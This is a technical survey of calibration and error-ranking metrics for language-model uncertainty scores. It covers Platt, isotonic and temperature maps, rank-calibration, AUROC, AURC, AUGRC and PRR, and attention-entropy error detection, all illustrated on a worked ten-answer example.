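The Brier score penalises both kinds of failure. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), which reports it alongside ECE, defines it as the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. For probabilities of error it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - E_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The original scores get 0.171, the constant 0.4 gets 0.240 and the compressed scores get 0.526. So the original scores beat the constant even though their ECE is worse. They are a little miscalibrated, but they do tend to be higher for wrong answers, and the squared error rewards that.

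The drawback of the Brier score is that it combines calibration and the ability to rank errors in one number. A Brier score of 0.24 might come from a constant equal to the overall error rate, which is perfectly calibrated, or from a score that ranks errors well but whose values are all too high. A fitted map could correct the high values, but it couldn't make the constant rank errors. The Brier score also depends on how common errors are. If 10% of answers are wrong, a constant of 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.09 with no ability to find errors, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without comparing it with the constant's.

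### Logistic, temperature and isotonic maps

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a curve with two parameters:

$$g(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(au + b)}}$$

The slope $a$ controls how quickly the probability rises with the score, and $b$ shifts the curve. The fitted values are those that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. For the ten answers, these are about $a = 5.49$ and $b = -3.16$. Fitting the compressed scores instead gives $a = 54.9$ and $b = -52.6$, with exactly the same probabilities. The jump in ECE from 0.075 to 0.5475 was therefore entirely due to scale, and a map with a slope and a shift removes it.

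| Score | Answer | Logistic map | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | right | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.20 | right | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.25 | right | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 0.18 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | right | 0.28 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | right | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.53 | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.66 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.86 | 1 |

A logistic map with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted such maps to the confidence that small language models state in their replies, and the slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. The maps could therefore correct the probabilities but could not improve the choice of which answers to keep. A negative slope reverses the order, so when a score's direction is in dispute, as with the Attention Score,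 the sign of the fitted slope also shows the direction for the data at hand.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter $T$. For a score that is already a probability, it divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$g(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{logit}(u)/T}}, \qquad \text{logit}(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1, but no value of $T$ moves a probability across 0.5. The compressed scores are all above 0.9, so temperature scaling can lower them towards 0.5 but not to the true error rate of 0.4. An attention entropy of 2.3 nats has no log-odds because it is greater than 1, so temperature scaling can't be applied to it. Some papers, including *Uncertainty Distillation*, use "Platt scaling" and "temperature scaling" interchangeably, so readers have to check whether the map included a shift.

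Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the score rises. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes the usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators. The algorithm starts with the ten outcomes in order of score: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average. The 1 in fourth place merges with the 0 after it to give 1/2, which is still higher than the following 0, so all three merge to give 1/3. The 1 in seventh place merges with the 0 in eighth to give 1/2. The result is 0 for the first three answers, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 1 for the last two.

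Measured on these four groups, ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.117, better than any result above. ECE has to be zero here because each fitted value is the error rate of its own group. The map now assigns zero chance of error to any answer with a score up to 0.25, based on only three correct answers. A test of the map therefore needs labelled answers that were not used to fit it. Guo and colleagues also assume that the test answers come from the same distribution as the answers used for fitting, and the algorithm has no safeguard for cases where they don't.

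The best map depends on the kind of score. Guo and colleagues tried several on image classifiers. For a 110-layer network classifying images into 100 categories, ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. They concluded that simple maps usually suffice. Their networks' output probabilities were mostly too extreme, which is the fault that temperature scaling corrects. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared the same methods on three confidence signals from language models, and temperature scaling did worst. Logistic scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and isotonic regression was unstable when the calibration set was small.

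With enough data, isotonic regression can greatly reduce calibration error. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to confidence that three models expressed in words or numbers. For one of the models, ECE fell on six of seven datasets, in one case from 0.38 to 0.014. On the seventh, it rose from 0.014 to 0.019. The model's confidence on that dataset was already close to calibrated, and a map fitted to a finite sample adds some error.

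Scores can also be rescaled without labels, but this doesn't produce calibration. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares two label-free rules with two maps fitted to answer quality. One label-free rule stretches the scores linearly to fill the range from 0 to 1. The other replaces each score with its quantile, so the median score becomes 0.5. Quantiles spread evenly over the range and average about 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, so they could only be calibrated for a model that is wrong half the time.

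The fitted maps had lower squared error for almost all the scores tested. Vashurin and colleagues recommend a variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines. Ordinary isotonic regression gives the same value to answers that had different scores, whereas the variant keeps their order, so the score remains useful for rejecting bad answers. None of the scores in their benchmark came from attention weights, but the maps can be fitted to attention-based scores in the same way.

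### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a standard that a raw score can meet without any map. They were dealing with scores whose ranges have nothing in common, some confined to the interval from 0 to 1 and others reaching values above 100. Their requirement is that higher uncertainty should go with lower average quality, whatever the scale. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. A score is rank-calibrated if

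$$P(U \le u) = P(q(U) \ge q(u)) \quad \text{for every } u$$

Under rank-calibration, an answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10%, for example, should have an expected quality among the highest 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between an answer's uncertainty rank, counted from the lowest, and its expected quality rank, counted from the highest, with both ranks expressed as percentages. Quality can be a graded measure, so the method doesn't need a cut-off between right and wrong.

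The ten answers can be split into five bins of two, in order of rising uncertainty. The shares of correct answers in these bins are 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the second and third bins are out of order. For the second bin, one of the other four bins has lower uncertainty but three have quality at least as high, and the difference between 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2. The difference is 1/4 for the first and third bins and zero for the last two, so the average over the five bins gives an RCE of 0.2. The compressed scores $0.9 + 0.1u$ also give 0.2, because RCE depends only on the order of the scores. With two bins of five answers each, the RCE is zero.

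Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong and a score is perfectly rank-calibrated, exactly one strictly decreasing function, $q$, turns the score into a calibrated confidence. By definition, 80% of the answers for which $q(u)$ is 0.8 are correct, and because $q$ is strictly decreasing, it assigns different confidences to different uncertainties. Rank-calibration is therefore the condition under which an order-preserving map could, in principle, calibrate the score perfectly.

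That makes it a natural first test for an attention score, and there is reason to expect some scores to fail it. If errors are common at both extremes of attention, as van Dijk's account allows, the error rate falls and then rises as attention widens. A logistic map can't correct this because it can only rise or only fall. Isotonic regression can remove small reversals by merging the answers that are out of order, but merging a long stretch of answers loses the information about how their error rates differ.

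Histogram binning can follow such a curve because it assigns each bin its own observed error rate, and these rates can go up and down. Huang and colleagues tried it on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, with answer quality measured by text overlap, binning lowered RCE from 0.209 to 0.047. However, a map that changes the order of answers can also fit reversals that are only noise.

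Rank-calibration does not measure how much the error rate changes. If 39% of a model's least uncertain answers are wrong and the rate climbs steadily to 41% for the most uncertain, RCE is zero even though the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Even a constant score technically satisfies the definition. A score that varies at random, with no relation to quality, gets an RCE of 1/2. A good RCE also does not imply a good ECE. Huang and colleagues prove that for any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

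Calibration can also vary between datasets for the same score and model. For the chat version of Llama 2, the negative log of the sequence probability had an RCE between 0.01 and 0.05 on TriviaQA, depending on the quality measure and sampling settings. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the RCE was between 0.10 and 0.21.

### Entropy calibration

The phrase "entropy calibration" sounds as if it should answer the question about attention entropy, but it refers to something else. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on text written by people:

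$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y} \sim \hat{p}}[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{Y})] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}[-\log \hat{p}(Y)]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ is the human one. Both sides are average surprisal under $\hat{p}$, the left for the model's own output and the right for human text.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 nats but an average log loss of 0.76 nats, so it is overconfident. A model that gives 0.7 passes because its entropy and average log loss are both 0.61. A model that gives 0.5 also passes because both are 0.69, even though its probability of heads is wrong.

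Cao and colleagues measured entropy calibration in four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. In models without instruction training, entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. They attribute this to accumulating errors, where the model writes an unusual token, takes it as input, and becomes less certain about what follows.

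Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. An exponent of −0.10, close to that found for newer models, would mean that scale must increase ten-billion-fold to reduce the error tenfold. Lowering the sampling temperature or training the model to follow instructions reduced the entropy but raised the log loss, and in the largest instruction-trained models the entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction that doesn't raise the log loss exists in theory, but their procedure is too slow to use.

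Even a model that predicts human text very accurately could have a large mismatch. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restate an earlier bound on the difference between the two sides for a text of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $M$ tokens and a prediction error of at most $\varepsilon$ per token:

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\bigl(T\log M + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

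Even if $\varepsilon$ is as small as $1/T$, the square root is about 1.4 and the bound exceeds $T \log M$, the highest entropy a text of that length can have, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, but Cao and colleagues also measured a growing gap in practice.

A more basic limitation of entropy calibration for predicting errors is that it uses no correctness labels. It compares average entropy with average log loss over whole collections of text, and the two could match even if a model's entropy were high on its correct answers and low on its false ones. Entropy calibration also doesn't carry over to attention. Log loss can be computed for the output distribution because that distribution predicts the next token of a human text, which is observed. Attention weights don't predict anything observed, so there is no loss to compare with attention entropy. The findings do suggest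 caution about length, since output entropy can rise over a long reply for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular statement in it is true.

### Calibration on average and within groups

ECE and the formal definition both average over all the answers in a test, so they can hide errors that cancel out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall.

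A score can have an ECE of zero overall and still be badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of questions, as error rates from the HalluScan benchmark illustrate. Cherif (2026) asked four small language models 50 questions from each of three datasets, for 200 answers per dataset. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the commonsense questions, 74% of the open-domain questions and 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, or about 56.5% of all 600 answers. A system that gave every answer a 56.5% chance of error would have an ECE of zero, but it would overstate the risk by 54 percentage points on commonsense questions and understate it by more than 36 on TruthfulQA.

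Fitting a better curve to the score doesn't solve this. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that the usual maps use only the score, so they cannot adjust for a model being more confident in some domains than in others. If a medical answer and a trivia answer both have an attention entropy of 0.6, they get the same probability. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the term "grouping loss" for the differences between groups that remain when the average is right, and warns that the error for some groups can be "catastrophically large".

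The stricter standard requires the probabilities to be right inside each group $G$:

$$P(E = 1 \mid r = p,\ x \in G) = p$$

When groups don't overlap, you can split the data and fit a separate calibration map for each group. But a single answer can be long, medical and in Spanish, and its one probability has to be calibrated for all three groups. Multicalibration methods are designed for this case. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies them to biographies, where confidence could be accurate for people overall but wrong for one sex, and measures the squared calibration error within each group.

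Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone lists, and each group needs enough labelled answers. It also doesn't require the probabilities to distinguish between answers within a group. A system that gave every commonsense answer 2.5%, every open-domain answer 74% and every TruthfulQA answer 93% would be calibrated within all three of Cherif's datasets.

### Detectors ranked by calibration and by AUROC

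Cherif also compared six error-detection methods on the same 600 answers. One had the model rate its own claims. Two sampled five replies and measured their agreement, one directly and the other through semantic entropy. The other three used, respectively, a second language model as a judge, a classifier that checks whether evidence supports a claim, and a search for outside evidence. None of the six uses attention weights, so the results bear on how calibration relates to ranking in general, not on attention scores in particular. Ranking is measured by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

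| Detector | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Evidence classifier | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Agreement between replies | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Model's own rating | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Second model as judge | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Search for evidence | 0.510 | 0.454 |

The two orders differ, and the top four rows are reversed. Semantic entropy has by far the lowest ECE but ranks errors barely better than chance, much like the constant 0.4 in the example of ten answers. Agreement between replies ranks errors better, but most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, where the actual error rates were 39% to 69%. A fitted map could correct much of this mismatch, but Cherif computed ECE without one, so the ECE column partly reflects which formulas happen to produce numbers near the overall error rate.

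Cherif also wrongly states that flipping scores, by replacing each score $s$ with $1 - s$, has no effect on calibration. The paper did this for semantic entropy, the judge and the search for evidence because these three detectors gave slightly higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Flipping the ten example scores in the same way raises their ECE from 0.075 to 0.425. In HalluScan, the search for evidence gave nearly every answer a score of about 0.94, which differs from the overall error rate of 56.5% by about 0.375. The flipped score of 0.06 differs from it by about 0.505, close to the 0.510 in the table. The low ECE for semantic entropy also comes from flipped scores, so the ranking of detectors by ECE could well be different without the flip.

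The AUROC column can also be misleading, because it pools three datasets with very different error rates. A system that scored each answer only by its dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on these 600 answers, far above the best detector in the table, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

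## Ranking errors and deciding when not to answer

A system that is allowed to decline questions needs a rule for choosing which ones. In selective prediction the rule is a threshold $t$ on the uncertainty score $u$. The system answers when $u$ is at or below $t$ and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the question to a person or a larger model. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

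$$\text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } u \le t}{\text{number of answers with } u \le t}$$

The table shows the selective risk at each possible coverage for the ten answers from the previous section, of which the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. The last column shows the selective risk for a perfect score, which would put all the right answers first.

| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect order |
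|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes a trade-off in which rejecting more examples lowers both risk and coverage. The risk falls only to the extent that the score ranks errors well. With a threshold of 0.5, the system gives six answers, one of them wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes two right answers and keeps the wrong one, so the risk rises from 17% to 25%.

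### AUROC

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_i < u_j \mid i \text{ is right},\ j \text{ is wrong})$$

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties conventionally counted as half. The four wrong and six right answers here form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place scores higher than three right answers, the one in seventh place scores higher than five, and the last two score higher than all six. That makes 20 correctly ordered pairs, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

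AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, as long as the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same. This makes it useful for studying a score separately from the model that produced it, but it can mislead someone choosing between two systems. Suppose a second model makes one mistake in ten answers, and that mistake ranks fifth in confidence. Four of the nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.44, worse than random ranking. Yet the second model's selective risk is no higher than the first model's at any coverage, and when both answer all ten questions, the second model's risk is 10% and the first model's is 40%.

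An AUROC below 1 doesn't always mean that a better uncertainty score exists. Suppose half of a model's answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the other half each have a 70% chance, and nothing else about them could help predict the errors. A score that gives exactly these probabilities is perfectly calibrated and uses all the available information. Its AUROC is 0.81, because some low-risk answers turn out wrong and some high-risk ones turn out right.

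### The risk-coverage curve and AURC

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is called AURC. On a finite test set AURC is just an average. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, it is the mean of the selective risks at equally spaced coverages. For the ten answers:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 0.40}{10} \approx 0.189$$

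Lower values are better. A perfect order gives 0.113, which isn't zero because a system that answers everything includes the four wrong answers. A random order gives 0.40 on average, the overall error rate. The score therefore gives (0.40 − 0.189) / (0.40 − 0.113), or 74%, of the possible improvement over a random order.

AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that is wrong 5% of the time gets an AURC of about 0.05 with a random score, far better than the 0.189 above. Some papers correct for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.076 for the ten answers. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the difference still varies with accuracy.

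Their main objection to AURC is the weight it gives to confident mistakes. A wrong answer ranked first counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage that risk is averaged over very few answers. Among ten answers, a mistake in first place adds 0.293 to AURC, while a mistake in last place adds 0.01. Two rankings with the same accuracy and AUROC can therefore have different AURCs. For example, AURC is 0.167 when the wrong answers are in places 6, 7, 8 and 9, and 0.208 when they are in places 3, 8, 9 and 10, although AUROC is 20/24 in both cases.

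In one comparison by Traub and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the system with higher accuracy and better ranking had the higher, and therefore worse, AURC. It made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones pushed up its AURC. The photographs behind the most confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may be especially sensitive to labelling mistakes.

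A heavy penalty for confident errors suits some uses. If a system will only give the 10% of answers it is most confident in, a mistake at the top of the ranking matters much more than one in the middle. AURC applies that penalty even when nobody intends to run the system at such low coverage.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by the total number of questions instead of the number answered. They call the result generalized risk:

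$$\text{generalized risk}(t) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } u \le t}{\text{number of questions}}$$

At 60% coverage, the ten answers have a selective risk of 1/6 and a generalized risk of 1/10. The selective risk is useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer they received, while the generalized risk is more useful to an operator estimating how many of the day's questions will end in an undetected error.

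AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. The generalized risks of the ten answers are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their average is 0.14. Traub and colleagues also derive a formula for the area under the continuous curve:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy, 0.6 in the example. The two terms are 0.04 and 0.08, which sum to 0.12. The simple average is higher because it uses the risk at the end of each step in coverage. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives exactly 0.12.

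The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, so it depends only on how often the model is wrong. The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, which isn't true of AURC. The weight of a mistake falls by the same amount with each place down the ranking. Among ten answers, a mistake in first place adds 0.10 to the simple average and one in last place adds 0.01.

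The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

AUGRC still depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the uncertainty score. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models had error rates of 67% and 31% on trivia. If the score had an AUROC of 0.83 for both, the AUGRC would be 0.26 for the small model and 0.08 for the large one, entirely because of their difference in accuracy.

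### Prediction rejection ratio

AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. A summary or translation usually has a graded quality score instead, and someone has to choose a cut-off before AUROC can be computed. Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice has been "quite arbitrary in the literature", which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) works with graded quality directly. It compares the improvement from rejecting answers by uncertainty with the improvement from rejecting the worst answers first:

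$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area for the score} - \text{area for a random order}}{\text{area for a perfect order} - \text{area for a random order}}$$

PRR is negative when the uncertainty score tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones. However, "PRR" can refer to either of two different curves.

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an oracle such as a human expert replaces each rejected answer with a correct one. The error rate over all questions then falls to zero as the system rejects more, and with a random score it falls in a straight line. This error rate is the same quantity as generalized risk. With right-or-wrong labels, putting the AUGRC formula into the ratio makes the accuracy cancel:

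$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a(1-a)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,a(1-a)} = 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$$

For the ten answers, this is 0.67. It contains the same information as AUROC, but guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. This agrees with the paper's statement that PRR allows comparisons between models with different error rates.

Vashurin and colleagues instead take the average quality of the answers that remain after rejection. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which applies PRR to programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, gives the steps explicitly, which are to sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones and average the quality of the rest. With right-or-wrong labels, that average is one minus the selective risk, so PRR becomes the 74% calculated from AURC. Like AURC, this version of PRR emphasizes confident mistakes and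 is sensitive to the error rate. It would be 0.81 and 0.67 for the two alternative orders above, whereas the original PRR is 0.67 for both.

Vazhentsev and colleagues, who developed RAUQ, use this second version but count only the part of the rejection curve where the system rejects at most 50% of answers, because they consider rejecting more "typically impractical". *ReDAct* (2026), which uses uncertainty to decide when a small model should hand over to a larger one, also stops at 50%, but because heavy rejection can artificially inflate the average quality of the remaining answers.

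Both reasons are sensible, but the cut changes what PRR measures. On the ten answers, averaging over rejection rates only up to 50% lowers PRR from 0.74 to 0.60. This leaves out coverages of 10% to 30%, where the score's ranking had no errors. A hospital that wants to send out only the safest fifth of its answers learns little from this PRR, because it includes only coverages of 50% and above.

| Metric | Ten answers | Perfect order | Random order | Changes with the error rate when AUROC stays the same |
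|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.40 | yes |
| AUGRC, by the formula | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | yes |
| PRR, errors over all questions | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | no |
| PRR, quality of remaining answers | 0.74 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| The same, first half only | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | yes |

When output quality is graded, a high PRR can also come with only a small practical gain. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* compares speech recognition with translation. In its main speech tests, most transcripts were nearly perfect and a few were very bad, so rejecting those few removed much of the error. Translation quality varied more evenly, and even rejecting translations in the best possible order was not much better than rejecting them at random. A PRR of 0.5 means half of the possible gain in both cases, but the possible gain is much larger for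 speech.

### Why rescaling a score leaves its ranking unchanged

A function $g$ is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. Applying such a function to an uncertainty score does not change any metric in the table.

1. If $u_i < u_j$, then $g(u_i) < g(u_j)$. If the two scores are equal, their outputs are equal too. Every pair of answers therefore keeps its order, and every tie stays a tie.
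2. AUROC depends only on how many pairs of right and wrong answers are in the correct order, so it stays the same.
3. Sorting the answers by $g(u)$ gives the same list as sorting them by $u$. The $k$ least uncertain answers are the same for every $k$, and the map doesn't affect whether they are right or wrong.
4. Selective risk and generalized risk are therefore the same at every coverage. So is the average quality of the remaining answers.
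5. AURC, AUGRC and both versions of PRR are computed from these curves, so they can't change either.

Only the threshold has to change, from $t$ to $g(t)$. Replacing each score $u$ with $0.9 + 0.1u$ in the previous section raised ECE from 0.075 to 0.5475 but left AUROC at 0.83, and a threshold of 0.95 now selects the same six answers that 0.5 selected before. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a system's stated error rates are accurate.

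The same proof explains why recalibration with a strictly increasing map can't repair a bad ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied the gap between real systems and a perfect ranking in image and language tasks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Methods that used more information about each input could improve the ranking, because they can give different probabilities to two answers with the same original score.

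Isotonic regression and histogram binning are not guaranteed to be strictly increasing, although *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists both among the maps that preserve order. Isotonic regression creates ties. On the ten answers, it ties three wrongly ordered pairs, which raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90. This gain comes from fitting the map to the same labels used to compute AUROC, so it is weak evidence of better ranking on new answers. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins, and Vashurin and colleagues warn that ranking quality can then vary "substantially and unpredictably".

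Temperature scaling is strictly increasing when it acts on a single probability of error, as in the previous section. Classifiers usually apply it to the raw scores of all the options before the softmax, which can change how the questions rank. Suppose one multiple-choice question has raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 0 and −10. The highest probability is 0.79 for the first question and 0.73 for the second. Dividing all the raw scores by 2 gives 0.58 and 0.62, so the second question now looks safer. Rabanser and Papernot find that such changes are rare.

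### When ranking is enough and when calibration is needed

If a clinic can check only fifty of a thousand answers, it just needs a good ranking of which are most likely to be wrong, so a score in nats works as well as a probability.

To keep the error rate among the answers it sends out unchecked below 2%, the clinic also has to know where in that order to stop. If the score has a calibrated map, the selective risk is the average stated probability among the answers sent out:

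$$\text{selective risk}(t) = \text{average of } r \text{ over answers with } r \le t$$

Limiting the average chance of error is different from limiting the chance of error for each answer. In the logistic map fitted to the ten answers, the six lowest error probabilities are 0.07, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.40. Only four of these answers meet a 20% limit on each answer, but all six can be given under a 20% limit on the average, because their average is 0.197.

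The clinic could also skip the map and use labelled answers to find a threshold with an acceptable selective risk. It would then know the overall error rate of the answers it sends out, but not the risk of any single answer. It would also need a large sample. On the ten answers, a threshold of 0.25 has a selective risk of zero, but only three answers fall below it. Even if each had a 40% chance of being wrong, all three would be right 22% of the time.

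Weighing costs also requires probabilities. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and declining costs $d$, answering is worthwhile when the expected loss is smaller than the cost of declining:

$$r \cdot c < d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{d}{c}$$

If a mistake costs fifty times as much as having a person check the answer, the system should answer only when the probability of error is below 2%. An attention entropy of 2.3 nats can't be compared with this limit because it isn't a probability, and a badly calibrated probability can lead to the wrong decision. For example, if a mistake costs five times as much as a check, the limit is 20%. The scores compressed to the range 0.91 to 0.99 are all above that limit, so the system would decline every question, even though the scores have an AUROC of 0.83.

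*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that minimising risk at a required coverage, maximising coverage under a limit on risk, and minimising total cost all lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts the inputs with the lowest expected loss. Ranking inputs well by expected loss therefore helps with all three goals. Calibration matters for setting the threshold when the goal is to stay within a risk limit or minimise total cost.

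### Using a threshold on a different dataset

A threshold that gives an acceptable risk on one dataset can give a very different risk on another, even if AUROC is the same on both. The simplest cause is a change in how often the model is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the example system gives five of its six right answers and one of its four wrong ones. Suppose these shares, 5/6 and 1/4, stay fixed while the overall error rate $e$ changes. The selective risk is then

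$$\frac{e/4}{e/4 + 5(1-e)/6}$$

The largest Qwen3 model gets 31% of trivia questions and 43% of medical exam questions wrong. At those error rates, the formula gives a selective risk (the error rate among answers that aren't withheld) of 12% on trivia and 18% on medicine. The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both, but a clinic that chose its threshold on trivia would send out about 50% more errors than it expected.

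A threshold can also fail because the scores shift. Attention entropy depends on text length, so shorter prompts can lower the scores of both right and wrong answers. If all ten example scores fell by 0.2, AUROC would still be 0.83, because subtracting a constant keeps their order. But a threshold of 0.5 would accept eight answers instead of six, and the selective risk would rise from 17% to 25%.

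An operator can correct the coverage without labels by choosing the threshold that accepts 60% of the new answers. In this example, that threshold also restores the original risk, because only the scores have changed. If the error rate has changed too, the risk can differ at the same coverage, and the operator needs labelled answers from the new dataset to measure it.

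## How well attention scores have predicted errors

Machine translation researchers compared attention with errors several years before the current work on chatbots. Their models used an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to generate the translation. The researchers studied the attention from each translated word to the source words. Most translated words correspond to one or two source words, so widely spread attention was a plausible sign that the model had failed to identify which source words to translate next.

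Fomicheva and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention entropy with people's ratings of translation quality in six language pairs. Entropy correlated with the ratings, but for most pairs the model's output probabilities correlated more strongly. Results also varied a lot between attention heads, and finding the best head required the ratings. These correlations measure how well entropy ranks translations by quality and don't test whether it is calibrated.

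Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the token probabilities of translation models were poorly calibrated and that attention entropy helped explain where. They reduced the calibration error with a form of temperature scaling in which the temperature changed from token to token, depending partly on attention entropy. The probabilities still came from the output layer, and attention only affected how much to adjust them. Later studies have used attention both as a score by itself and as a correction to output probabilities.

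### Attention spread as a score by itself

The broadest test of attention spread alone is the HeadEntropy study. Ostmeier and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-4-12B and three sizes of Qwen3 on five datasets. These were TriviaQA; MedMCQA; the mathematics problems in MATH; HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several supplied passages; and FEVER, where it checks claims against evidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer, option or label. The only metric was AUROC, so the study measured how well the scores ranked correct answers against incorrect ones.

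The table shows AUROC for scores that need no training, averaged over the models.

| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention Score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
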